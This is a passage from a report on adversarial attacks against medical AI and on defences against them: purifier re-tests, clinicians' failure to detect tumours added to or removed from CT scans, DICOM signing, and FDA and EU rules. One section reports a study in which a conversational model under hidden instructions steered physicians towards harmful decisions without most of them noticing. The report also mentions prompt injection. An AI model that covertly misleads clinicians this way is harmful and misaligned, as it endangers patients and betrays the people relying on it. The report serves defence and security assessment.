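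The low-frequency attack spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels, which the purifier's noise masks less easily than sharp ones. It limits the perceptual distance LPIPS instead of the L∞ distance, so its changes are new to a classifier trained on L∞ attacks. Even with DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier, accuracy fell to 0.78%. On ImageNet, DiffPure's accuracy under the same attack was 0% with all three classifiers. Kassis and colleagues took their LPIPS limit from earlier work outside medicine, so a radiologist might notice such changes on an X-ray.

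The main theoretical argument for diffusion purification is Nie and colleagues' proof that added noise brings attacked and clean images closer together. But the purifier then removes the noise with a neural network, which has weaknesses of its own. Kassis and colleagues challenge the argument by proving that an attack with accurate gradients through the whole system steers this network towards images that the classifier mislabels.

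Incorrect gradients can make a new purifier look far better than an old one. MimicDiffusion, which generates an image from noise and uses the input only for guidance, had a reported robust accuracy of 92.67%. Kassis and colleagues included the guidance in the gradients and measured 25.78% by majority vote and 2.73% when all 128 purified copies had to be classified correctly.

Testing has improved since then. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) evaluates its purifier with 200 PGD steps, 20 random draws per step and exact gradients, because AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) propose a purifier that repeatedly adjusts the image using denoised versions from several noise levels. They tested it with four adaptive attacks, including the one from *DiffBreak*, and report higher robust accuracy than earlier purifiers, although L2 attacks remained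 harder to resist. They also found that attacks with incomplete gradients severely overstated this type of purifier's robustness. No purifier in these re-tests kept its original robustness figure, so people other than the developers need to test a new purifier before a hospital relies on it.

### How much an attacker would know

It may be unrealistic to assume that someone attacking a hospital's model fully knows the defence, because the supplier can keep the model's weights and the detector's threshold secret. Levy and colleagues point out that hospital imaging networks are closed, whereas someone attacking a face-recognition system usually controls the image from the start. They recommend securing the network and digitally signing images rather than relying on detectors of adversarial attacks.

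However, secrecy protects less than it seems to. Levy and colleagues note that an attacker could buy a commercial product and extract the model from it. They attacked the denoiser without using the target's weights, by training substitute models with the same defence. The resulting images reduced the target's accuracy to 3%. Athalye and colleagues argue that any convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training method and query the system.

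*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), a November study of AI agents that read web pages, measured how much accuracy falls when the attacker knows about the defence. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about the defence and 8.3% when the attacker did. With added random no, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, but the drops are much larger than the sampling error.

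A defence can also be useful because it makes attacks take more computing time. The successful attack on a diffusion purifier in *Keep It Real* took two days on two high-end graphics cards. That could deter someone who wants to alter thousands of insurance claims, but probably not someone who needs to change one patient's scan. Athalye and colleagues reject computing time as a measure of robustness, since a model is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. The time needed can also fall quickly. Kassis and colleagues published their attack software, which runs parts of the calculation up to 41 times faster.

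Developers can account for this uncertainty by reporting separate results for attackers who do not know about the defence, those who know its design, and those who have the complete system. A hospital can then use the result that fits its situation. If it later learns that someone has copied the model, it will already know how much protection remains.

### When nobody has run an adaptive test

Without an adaptive test, an assessor can conclude only that the defence stopped the attacks in the study. For example, the October 2026 noise-based detector caught 94.8% of standard attacks on average, but that figure does not measure how well it would catch attacks by someone who knew about it.

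The defence might still work. Standard adversarial training kept its claimed accuracy when Athalye and colleagues re-tested it, and Medical Aegis did well in its developers' own adaptive tests. All thirteen defences tested in 2020 and all five medical ones failed, but the researchers did not choose them at random, so these results can't be used to estimate how often new defences fail.

If a detector has not been tested against attackers who know about it, a cautious assessor can assume that it catches none of their attacks and use the robust accuracy of the classifier alone. A purifier that has not been tested this way needs more care, because it changes the classifier's input and could make some errors more likely. The assessor would have to ask for a test of the purifier and classifier together, or limit the claim to attackers who do not know about the purifier.

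## Clinicians, hospital security and the record of real attacks

If nobody has tested a defence against an attacker who knows about it, the main safeguard left is the doctor who uses the model. How much a doctor can catch depends on whether the attacker leaves the visible signs of disease alone, changes them, or changes the model's advice.

### When the scan still shows the truth

A faint adversarial pattern changes the model's answer but not what a radiologist sees. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) suggest that experts may easily catch such attacks because the model's answer no longer matches the image. They say the same of replacing the original with an entirely new image, since earlier scans and clinical notes would reveal the swap.

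This only works if the doctor looks at the scan and trusts their own reading over the model's. A model that sets the order in which a radiologist reads X-rays can delay the diagnosis of a collapsed lung before anyone has looked at the image.

Experiments with faulty AI advice give some idea of how often doctors overrule a model, although they did not involve attacks. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, in which 457 US clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had used did little to help.

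In the other experiment, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Physicians whose advice contained planted errors in three of the six cases averaged 73.3% on a reasoning score, compared with 84.9% for those with accurate advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the faulty advice may have been larger.

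Doctors can also improve on bad advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 US critical care physicians six difficult cases in which a model's recommendations were often poor. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the model.

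Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians deferred more to a model when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. A hospital could have doctors record their reading before seeing the model's suggestion, but this would take up some of the time the model was meant to save.

### Tumours added to CT scans and removed from them

An attacker can also change the anatomy shown in an image, for example by adding a tumour, so that the doctor and the model are both given false evidence. Training a model to resist small perturbations doesn't help here, because a model that reports the added tumour is describing the image accurately, even though the patient doesn't have that tumour.

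*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) describes software that does this automatically for lung cancer. It cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks the centre and uses a GAN to fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. One GAN, trained on nodules 10 to 16 mm across, adds tumours. Another, trained on harmless nodules under 3 mm, replaces tumours with healthy-looking tissue. The software then adds noise like the scanner's own and pastes the cube back.

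Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience read 80 scans without knowing that 60 of them were altered. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of readings where a tumour had been added and found no cancer in 94% of readings where one had been removed, although the paper's table of counts by patient gives 90% for removals. On the unaltered scans they missed one cancer in 30 readings and diagnosed none that wasn't there, so poor reading does not explain their errors on the altered ones. Only one radiologist mentioned anything odd, which was some noise near a removed tumour.

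The researchers then explained the attack and asked the same radiologists to look for tampering in 20 more scans. The radiologists still misread 60% of the scans with added tumours (9 of 15 readings) and 87% of those with removed tumours (13 of 15), though there were only five scans of each kind. Treating the readings as independent gives 95% intervals of roughly 36% to 80% and 62% to 96%, but the true uncertainty is greater because the radiologists all read the same scans. The test is good evidence that a warning is not enough, but it can't measure how much a warning helps.

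Removed tumours were especially hard to spot. According to the paper, the radiologists recognised 2 of 30 removals and reported 5 that had not happened. Cruder tampering was much easier to catch. When the researchers pasted ready-made tumours into 10 scans, one radiologist identified all 10 but also called 3 of 10 genuine scans fake.

### Falsified mammograms and generated X-rays

In the Pittsburgh study, Zhou and colleagues used GANs to add or remove signs of cancer in 363 mammogram images that a diagnostic model had classified correctly. The model's classification changed for 42 of the 44 images with signs removed and 209 of the 319 with signs added, or 69.1% overall.

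Five breast imaging specialists then judged whether each of 436 images was real, without making a diagnosis. Half of the images were fake. The specialists next studied 100 real images beside their altered versions, then judged a new set of 440.

| Reader's experience | Fakes spotted before training (%) | Real images recognised before (%) | Fakes spotted after training (%) | Real images recognised after (%) |
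|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29 | 94 | 30 | 85 |
| 13 years | 51 | 65 | 65 | 49 |
| 12 years | 35 | 100 | 51 | 97 |
| 7 years | 71 | 94 | 70 | 95 |
| Under 1 year | 44 | 61 | 27 | 65 |

Training clearly helped only the reader with 12 years of experience. The reader with 13 years spotted more fakes after training but recognised fewer real images, which suggests they had become more inclined to call any image fake. The least experienced reader was close to guessing both before and after training. UPMC (2021), the hospital group involved, said in a press release that the readers were 29% to 71% accurate at judging authenticity, but those figures are the shares of fakes they spotted before training. Their accuracy on all the images was 53% to 82%.

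If attacks were rare, most alarms raised by human readers would be false, as with automatic detectors. If one mammogram in 10,000 were altered, the reader with 12 years of experience would raise nearly 600 false alarms for each altered image found, even after training.

Radiologists do somewhat better with X-rays that are entirely generated. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a study of 17 radiologists from six countries. When researchers asked them to rate image quality and mention anything unusual, 41% noticed the AI-generated images. Once they knew that some images were synthetic, they told real from fake with an average accuracy of 75%, and years of experience made no difference.

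JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* also reports that the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and generated images, so the fakes were clinically convincing. Such images are most useful for fraud, such as supporting an insurance claim for a fracture that never happened. The insurer may have no earlier scan or examination to compare them with.

### A model secretly told to mislead

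Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, tested a threat that requires no altered image. In this October experiment, 225 physicians from 42 countries made a series of decisions about anonymised patients in neurocritical care, which treats life-threatening conditions of the brain and nerves. Each physician used the same conversational model under two sets of hidden instructions, one to steer the physician towards the correct option and the other towards a harmful one. Experts had agreed on both options in advance.

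With the harmful instructions, the share of harmful decisions rose from 2% to 49%, and the share of correct ones fell from 83% to 25%. In all, 190 physicians made at least one harmful decision, compared with 21 when the model had the correct instructions. Of these physicians, 141 of the 190 reported nothing unusual about the model. Only two physicians suspected systematic steering or manipulation. Clinical experience gave no clear protection.

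When an adversarial image causes a model to err, the doctor can compare the model's answer with the image. Here the model followed its instructions, and it could generate arguments for the harmful option in conversation over several decisions. The patient data were genuine, so adversarial training, purification and checks on the scans would not have helped. An attacker would need to change the model's instructions, either by gaining access to the system that stores them or by planting text that the model treats as an instruction. One such change could affect every doctor who uses the model.

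The physicians did far worse than those in the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, where the model often gave poor advice but was not instructed to mislead. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but physicians can probably reject a poor recommendation more easily when it comes without a conversation designed to persuade them to accept it.

### Digital signatures and the path from scanner to model

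A doctor looks for signs of tampering in the picture. A digital signature instead protects a fingerprint of the file, like the one that Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues suggested storing, so that software can check for any later change. A hospital would use it as follows:

1. The scanner calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the image data that changes if even one pixel changes.
2. The scanner encrypts the hash with a private key that no other device has. The result is the signature, which the scanner stores in the image file.
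3. Just before the model reads the scan, the receiving software calculates the hash again and compares it with the signed one, which it recovers using the scanner's public key.
4. If the two differ, or if the signature is missing, the software withholds the scan from the model and alerts staff.

A scan fails the signature check if an attacker shifts one pixel by one grey level, just as it would if they added a tumour. The check does not flag a scan for showing a rare disease, as a one-class detector might. The software has to reject unsigned scans, or an attacker could bypass the check by deleting the signature.

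DICOM, the international standard for medical image files, sets the rules for signing scans. Under the basic rules in DICOM (2026), a system that receives a signed image must check the signature "wherever possible". If a permitted change of format may have broken a signature, the system removes the signature before sending the image on, and signs the parts it was able to verify. An attacker who controls such a system could sign a false image. A stricter option in the same edition requires systems to store and forward every value bit for bit, which keeps the scanner's signature valid.

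DICOM's 2026 edition still allows the old hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, for which researchers can construct two different files with the same hash. Someone who helps create a scan file could prepare harmless and harmful versions that share a hash, though an outsider can't readily use this weakness to alter a scan that is already signed. In the March 2026 draft *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, Zhang, Ge and colleagues propose phasing out SHA-1 and adding modern methods.

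Hospitals also need to control the network that carries the scans. With a hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues tried to break into its radiology department. They waited at night until cleaners opened the doors, then took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between the CT scanner's workstation and the network. They could reach the device wirelessly from a waiting room about 20 metres away. It intercepted a scan of a medical dummy, which the hospital's system had sent unencrypted, and captured the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff within ten minutes.

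The supplier of the image archive, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the researchers that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice". Encryption would have protected the scans in transit but not in storage, where a digital signature can still reveal tampering.

Mirsky and colleagues had never seen an image archive that used signatures. Adoption still seems to be poor. The security writer tmart234 reports in *DICOM Security 102* that most manufacturers have not implemented the standard's security features, and Digital Health Insights describes secure DICOM as complex and expensive. Mirsky told Fischer in *Researchers orchestrate malware attack to expose imaging vulnerabilities* (2019) that hospitals focus on outside attacks and neglect their internal networks. Mirsky also explains in JD Supra's *Addressing Deep Fake Scans Is Critical* that some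 hospitals cannot switch on common protections because their systems are too outdated. Levy and colleagues recommended signatures in 2022, and the researchers who tested generated X-rays were still recommending them in 2026.

### What a valid signature misses

The table assumes that the scanner signs each image and that software checks the signature just before the model reads it.

| Attack | Does the check catch it? |
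|---|---|
| Adversarial pattern added to a stored scan | Yes |
| Tumour added between the scanner and the archive | Yes |
| Generated X-ray sent as if it came from the scanner | Yes, if the software rejects unsigned images |
| Genuine scan moved to another patient's record | Only if the signature covers the patient's identity |
| Malware changes the scan before signing | No |
| A sticker, object or camera angle changes what the device records | No |
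| An insider misuses the signing key | No |
| Hostile text in the patient's notes | No |
| Someone changes the model's instructions | No |

A digital signature covers only the parts of the file that the signer selects, and only from the moment of signing. One type of DICOM signature confirms that the pixels are the ones a technician or physician saw when approving the image. If malware had already added a tumour by then, the altered scan would still pass the signature check.

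Insiders are harder to stop. According to DICOM (2024), service or installation engineers typically set up the private key that a device signs with, so a dishonest engineer could copy it. A dishonest clinician does not need the key. In the insurance example of Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, a dermatologist could photograph a mole at a misleading angle, and the camera would give the photograph a valid signature. To detect this, the insurer would need someone else to photograph or examine the mole.

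Signing scans also does not protect a model from false text. ConsultantLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* describes tests in which language models accepted fabricated information in 31.7% of 158,000 prompts. Some tests used real discharge summaries with one false statement added. *Multi-model assurance analysis* (2025) reports that six language models elaborated on a single invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases. A prompt designed to prevent this lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%.

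These tests used false facts, but an attacker could also write commands. *Medical LLMs Exposed to Prompt Injection Risks* warns that such commands could lead a model to recommend unsafe treatment. Hospitals could sign clinical notes as well as scans, but a signature would only show who filed a note and whether it had changed since. Text supplied by a patient or another clinic could still be false or hostile.

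### The record of real attacks

The evidence that these attacks are possible is much stronger than the evidence that anyone has used them on patients. *Medical Device Image Tampering* (2019), a security briefing from the US Department of Health and Human Services, describes one break-in, the test that Mirsky and colleagues ran with the hospital's permission. In the same year, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues knew of no sophisticated attack on medical AI. The briefing does not survey incident databases, device recalls or reports to regulators, and both sources date from 2019, so they cannot show what has happened since.

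A thorough search of those records that found no attacks would still be only weak evidence that none had taken place. Even where the law requires incidents to be reported, an attack enters the records only if someone notices an error, recognises it as deliberate and files a report. The radiologists in the blind CT test did not suspect tampering, and most of the physicians misled by the conversational model reported nothing unusual. A missed tumour also looks like an ordinary diagnostic mistake unless investigators have a trusted copy of the original scan.

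Suppose each attack had a 1% chance of being reported, independently of the others. The chance that 100 attacks would produce no reports would then be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the chance of a report were 50%, the chance that even ten attacks would all go unreported would be less than 0.1%. The 1% and 50% are invented, but the calculation shows why an absence of reports is more reassuring in a hospital that checks signatures and keeps original scans, since these make attacks easier to detect.

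### How realistic is the threat?

Security researchers who take the threat seriously point to attackers' access and motives. Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 medical image servers exposed to the internet. They suggest that an attacker might fake a tumour to make a political candidate withdraw, or alter a few scans and demand payment to reveal which ones. In *Maliciously Tampering with Medical Imagery*, the security expert Schneier (2019) doubted that the medical device industry had thought about data integrity at all. MedicalExpo e-Magazine's *Do No Harm* reported that speakers at a radiology congress in 2026 warned that attackers were gaining new ways in as radiology adopted AI.

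There are also good reasons to doubt that attackers would tamper with scans. An attacker who has broken into a hospital's network can steal records, lock the computers for ransom or change a written report without a generative model. Doctors may also order further tests before treating a patient, which could expose a false tumour. Mirsky and colleagues reply that doctors treat some patients based on the scan alone, and that a frightening diagnosis can achieve the attacker's aim even if no treatment follows.

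Reviewers of medical AI tests also disagree about what counts as realistic. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of tests on language models, classes a study of hostile instructions in oncology and a study of invented details as not mimicking the real world, citing "Intentional Misrepresentation" for both. This is sensible for estimating how often a model fails in everyday use, but it is a poor reason to leave such tests out of a security assessment, because real attackers misrepresent things on purpose.

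A clinic altering the photographs it sends to an insurer is more plausible than an outsider altering scans that never leave a hospital. The clinic already controls the photographs, and its payment may depend on what they show. The outsider has to break into the hospital's network and may earn nothing from it.

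## What regulators and standards ask for now

Official documents in the United States and the European Union name adversarial attacks on medical AI. None sets a minimum robust accuracy for devices or requires testing on attacks left out of a device's development. The European document is a law that does not yet apply to medical devices, and the American one is a draft.

Laws bind manufacturers. Guidance describes how a regulator expects them to comply, but they can usually use another method. Technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, though following a recognised standard can make authorisation easier.

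Device rules may also not cover one of the more plausible attacks, in which a clinic alters its photographs to deceive an insurer. The rules cover most software that diagnoses disease from a scan, but US law excludes much administrative software from the definition of a medical device. If an insurer uses a melanoma classifier only to check claims, device regulators may never have reviewed it.

### Section 524B

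The main binding rule in the United States is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which has applied since March 2023. Its text, *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code, requires a company that applies to sell a "cyber device" to:

- submit a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses after the device goes on sale
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and release updates and patches
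- list the device's software components, including open-source ones

A cyber device contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, interprets this definition broadly. Even a USB port counts as an ability to connect, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the agency's current cybersecurity guidance. An X-ray classifier on a hospital network would almost certainly count as a cyber device.

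Section 524B doesn't mention AI or any particular attack, so whether it applies to adversarial examples depends on what counts as a vulnerability. The FDA's guidance defines one as a weakness in a system or its implementation that someone could exploit. A classifier that misses a collapsed lung after a faint change to the X-ray seems to fit that definition.

If it does, the company has to fix "known unacceptable vulnerabilities" on a regular cycle, and critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. This duty suits ordinary software flaws better than adversarial examples. A patch can completely fix an ordinary flaw, but no known training method removes every adversarial example from a large network. The law sets no numerical limit, so someone has to decide how much weakness is acceptable.

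Section 524B's duties apply when a manufacturer submits an application, so a device authorised before March 2023 comes under them only when its manufacturer applies to change it. But Congress left in place the FDA's wider authority over the security of older devices.

### The February 2026 cybersecurity guidance

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains how manufacturers can meet section 524B. It is final and replaced a June 2025 version, but its recommendations are not binding. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA issued the new version as a "Level 2" document, a category for minor changes and clarifications. The certification body NSF found no new technical obligations in it, only a closer link to the international quality standard ISO 13485.

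The guidance mentions AI only once, in stating that its general security aims apply to devices that contain AI. Several of its recommendations are still relevant to adversarial attacks. It advises manufacturers to assume that an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay the data on it. Mirsky and colleagues had roughly that control after connecting their small computer beside the CT scanner. A manufacturer who followed this advice could not dismiss altered scans on the grounds that hospital networks are closed.

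The manufacturer also could not rely on the lack of recorded attacks. The FDA says nobody can calculate the likelihood of a security incident from historical data, so a security assessment should consider how easily someone could exploit a weakness. It adds that if a tester can exploit a weakness before the device goes on sale, attackers will probably find it easier to exploit as the device ages. By this reasoning, a successful laboratory attack matters even if no hospital has reported one.

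The recommended tests are less well suited to the problem. Those listed in Innolitics' transcript include fuzz testing, penetration testing and tests of each defence against the manufacturer's own threat model. Fuzz testing feeds a program malformed or unexpected data to see whether it fails. It can find an image file that crashes the software, but an adversarial X-ray is a valid file with ordinary pixel values. Random changes are also a poor substitute for an attack, as Bortsova and colleagues found when they shuffled adversarial perturbations.

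Penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the system, could include adversarial examples. In its guidance, the FDA doesn't ask for them, but it does ask for a report on the testers' independence and expertise and on the test's scope, length, methods and results. A reviewer could see from this report whether anyone attacked the classifier and whether those testers knew about its purifier or detector.

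The FDA's guidance recommends using cryptography to verify that incoming data has not been altered in transit or in storage. It addresses the data's validity separately. It also advises against cryptographic methods that current standards have deprecated or disallowed. A device that signed scans with MD5 or SHA-1 could therefore comply with DICOM's 2026 edition and still depart from the FDA's advice.

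The guidance comes closest to addressing unseen attacks in a passage on resilience, which it describes as a safety margin against "unknown future vulnerabilities". Its examples are isolating one software process from another, restoring a trusted configuration and continuing to work when the network fails. These measures limit the damage after a break-in, but they don't help when a classifier is running normally and misclassifies an altered image.

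### The January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) deals with AI directly, but it appears to have still been a draft at the start of December 2026. The agency labels it a draft and "not for implementation". Finalising it was a second-tier priority for the FDA in fiscal 2026. On 1 October 2026 the agency moved it to the top tier for the following twelve months, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). The security company Blue Goat Cyber still described it as a draft on 22 October, and The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists two final rules on particular types of software but no AI guidance.

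The cybersecurity section of the FDA's draft guidance describes model evasion as crafting or modifying inputs so that a model misclassifies them, which is an adversarial attack as this report uses the term. It also lists data poisoning, model theft, data leaks and several ways an attacker could degrade a model over time. The FDA asks applicants to explain why their tests suit these risks. The tests should include at least fuzz testing and penetration testing.

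The draft suggests countering evasion with adversarial training and strict checks that inputs match expected patterns. It says applicants who use adversarial training should explain how they manage any loss of performance on clean inputs. This is sensible because a hospital will see far more clean scans than attacked ones.

The draft doesn't specify which attacks to train on, how large a perturbation budget to use or how much accuracy should remain. An applicant could follow its advice by training and testing on FGSM with the same tiny budget and reporting a small loss of clean accuracy. The draft also doesn't recommend testing against an adaptive attack, although Levy and colleagues showed in 2022 how badly medical defences can do against one.

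The draft's advice on input checks is also vague, leaving applicants to choose how strict the checks should be. A check on file format, image size and pixel range would pass almost every adversarial X-ray. A one-class detector is stricter but raises more false alarms.

Where the risk justifies it, the draft also asks for evidence that a model is robust to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data". This wording covers a new scanner or a different mix of patients more clearly than it covers an intelligent attacker. A known attack such as PGD is foreseeable, but an unseen attack may be foreseeable only in the general sense that someone will eventually invent one.

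The draft is much stricter about ordinary test data. It says developers should keep those data away from the people building the model and should generally collect them from different hospitals. The same reasoning supports keeping test attacks out of training, but the draft applies it only to patients and hospitals.

It also describes plans for monitoring a device in use, including for corrupted or shifting inputs. The FDA generally does not require such a plan for a device cleared through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. It can require one through a "special control", a binding condition on a particular device type. One of the two rules of 30 November set special controls for software that analyses images from capsule endoscopy, where a patient swallows a small camera. The Priority Review lists algorithm failure,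 false positives and electromagnetic compatibility among the risks these controls address.

Conversational models have even less specific guidance. FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in August to collect opinions on generative AI devices, and Taylor reports that drafting guidance on them is another priority for fiscal 2027. Blue Goat Cyber writes that the security section of an AI application should now address prompt injection, which is hostile text that a model treats as an instruction. This may reflect what reviewers ask in practice, but the draft's list of threats does not name prompt injection.

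### Changing a defence after authorisation

A defence against unseen attacks will need updates as researchers discover new ones. If every update required a new application, a hospital might have to keep using a model with a published weakness for months. A predetermined change control plan is meant to avoid this delay for changes the manufacturer describes in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

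The FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices on 4 December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, and Yoo (2025) reports that it issued a further final version on 18 August 2025. The guidance is not binding and the plans are optional, but the FDA's power to authorise them comes from statute. The three parts of a plan describe the changes, set out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

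A plan can cover an update to a defence if the manufacturer describes the update in enough detail beforehand. Suppose the manufacturer of a pneumothorax classifier commits in its plan to retraining the same network whenever testers find an attack that reduces its accuracy below 70%. The manufacturer will release the new version only if accuracy under that attack rises above 70% and sensitivity on clean X-rays falls by no more than one percentage point. The plan doesn't need to name the attack, because it specifies the procedure and the conditions for release. The FDA might not accept a trigger this open, because it expects planned changes to be specific.

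The conditions may also be hard to meet or to check. In the CIFAR-10 results that Lin and colleagues reprint, L∞ training lowered clean accuracy by eight points, far more than this plan would allow. If sensitivity is about 90%, a test on 1,000 X-rays with a collapsed lung has a standard error of about 0.95 points, nearly as large as the drop the plan permits. Running the old and new versions on the same X-rays would make the comparison more precise.

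| Change to the pneumothorax system | Likely route in the United States |
|---|---|
| Fix a flaw in the code that opens image files | No new application, if the fix has no other effect on the device |
| Retrain the same network on a newly discovered attack | No new application, if an authorised plan covers it and the new version passes the plan's tests |
| Raise a detector's threshold within limits stated in the plan | No new application |
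| Put a diffusion purifier in front of the classifier | Probably a new application, unless the plan described this purifier |
| Use the model to diagnose a different disease | New application |

The first row is based on separate FDA guidance on software changes, which lets manufacturers document a change that only strengthens cybersecurity. Adversarial training rarely fits that exception because it also changes the model's outputs on clean scans.

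The February 2026 guidance has a related weakness. It asks for less security documentation when a change is unlikely to affect cybersecurity. Innolitics' transcript gives the example of an algorithm change that leaves the software's architecture, structure and connections unchanged. Retraining a classifier fits this description, but it can substantially change how well the model resists attack, as the ResNet-50 results on Kang and colleagues' benchmark showed. Although the FDA says it will still consider known security concerns for any change, a manufacturer could replace a robust model with a fragile one and reasonably believe that the shorter documentation was enough.

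### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the only law covered here that names adversarial examples. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks on AI. These attacks include data poisoning, the poisoning of pretrained components, and inputs designed to make a model make mistakes, which the Act calls "adversarial examples or model evasion".

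This is broader than the FDA draft's advice to consider adversarial training and input checks. Detecting and responding to an attack could include abstention. The mention of pretrained components is also relevant to the many medical classifiers that start from public ImageNet weights, although it concerns tampered-with components rather than shared weights making black-box attacks easier.

Article 15 sets no numerical threshold, and its phrase "where appropriate" is open to interpretation. Article 9 partly fills the gap by requiring manufacturers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. Manufacturers therefore can't choose a pass mark after seeing the results, but they can choose an easy one. Neither article requires testing with adaptive attacks or mentions attacks that nobody has tried yet.

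The same article requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's weaknesses. This covers an outsider who breaks into a hospital network, but it may not cover a clinic that alters its own photographs, because the clinic may be an authorised user. The separate passage on adversarial examples doesn't limit who the attacker is, so a manufacturer would be unwise to ignore insiders.

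Under the AI Act, an AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, requires an independent organization called a notified body to assess it. Most software that informs a diagnosis needs such an assessment. The notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the medical device assessment, so the manufacturer doesn't have to go through a separate procedure and can keep one set of technical documents for both laws.

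The Medical Device Regulation already requires software to follow the state of the art in development, risk management and information security. Manufacturers must also state the minimum IT security measures that the device needs, including protection against unauthorised access. These requirements don't mention adversarial examples, though a notified body could argue that the state of the art now includes testing for them.

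Article 15 did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026. The Act as adopted sets a starting date of 2 August 2027 for AI in such products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed waiting until the supporting standards were ready, with 2 August 2028 as the latest date. A postponement changes the law only once the EU has adopted it and published it in its Official Journal, so manufacturers need to check there which date is in force. A device on sale before the starting date comes under Article 15 only if its design later changes significantly.

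In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's list of products. Article 15, which explicitly mentions adversarial examples, would then no longer apply to them directly. The Commission would instead introduce AI requirements through the medical device rules, so an explicit mention of adversarial examples would apply to medical devices only if those later rules included one.

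The AI Act has its own version of a change control plan. For systems that continue to learn after going on sale, a change doesn't trigger a new assessment if the manufacturer planned it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documents. This provision applies less clearly to a classifier whose weights stay fixed until the manufacturer retrains it.

### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. These regulations, which are based on European directives from the 1990s, are binding but don't mention adversarial attacks. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

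The MHRA has worked with the FDA and Health Canada on two sets of short, non-binding principles, one for machine learning in medical devices (2021) and one for change control plans (2023). The 2021 principles include good security practice but do not prescribe a robustness test. In October 2026, RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reported that American and British regulators were still discussing how to design rules better suited to generative AI.

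### Technical standards

The ISO/IEC 24029 series is the most closely related to the mathematics of robustness. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys ways of assessing neural networks. Part 2, a standard from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which prove that a network behaves as required for every input in a stated region. Bound propagation is one such method.

The standard lets its user choose the size of the region. A manufacturer could therefore follow it carefully and still prove robustness only to changes much smaller than those Ma and colleagues used to defeat a chest X-ray classifier.

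IEC 81001-5-1, published in 2021, sets out security activities over the life of health software, including threat modelling and penetration testing. The FDA's guidance suggests the standard as one possible development framework and says it may partly meet the FDA's recommendations on testing. The standard doesn't single out AI models, so whoever writes the threat model decides whether to include altered images.

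ANSI/AAMI SW96 is an American standard for managing security risks in medical devices. It builds on the method that manufacturers already use for safety risks, and the FDA's guidance recommends the kind of risk management plan and report that SW96 describes. A newer companion document, AAMI CR515:2025, gives detailed advice on threat modelling for devices that use machine learning, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*. A manufacturer using both would at least have to consider attacks on the model, but threat modelling only identifies what could go wrong, so someone still has to test the defence.

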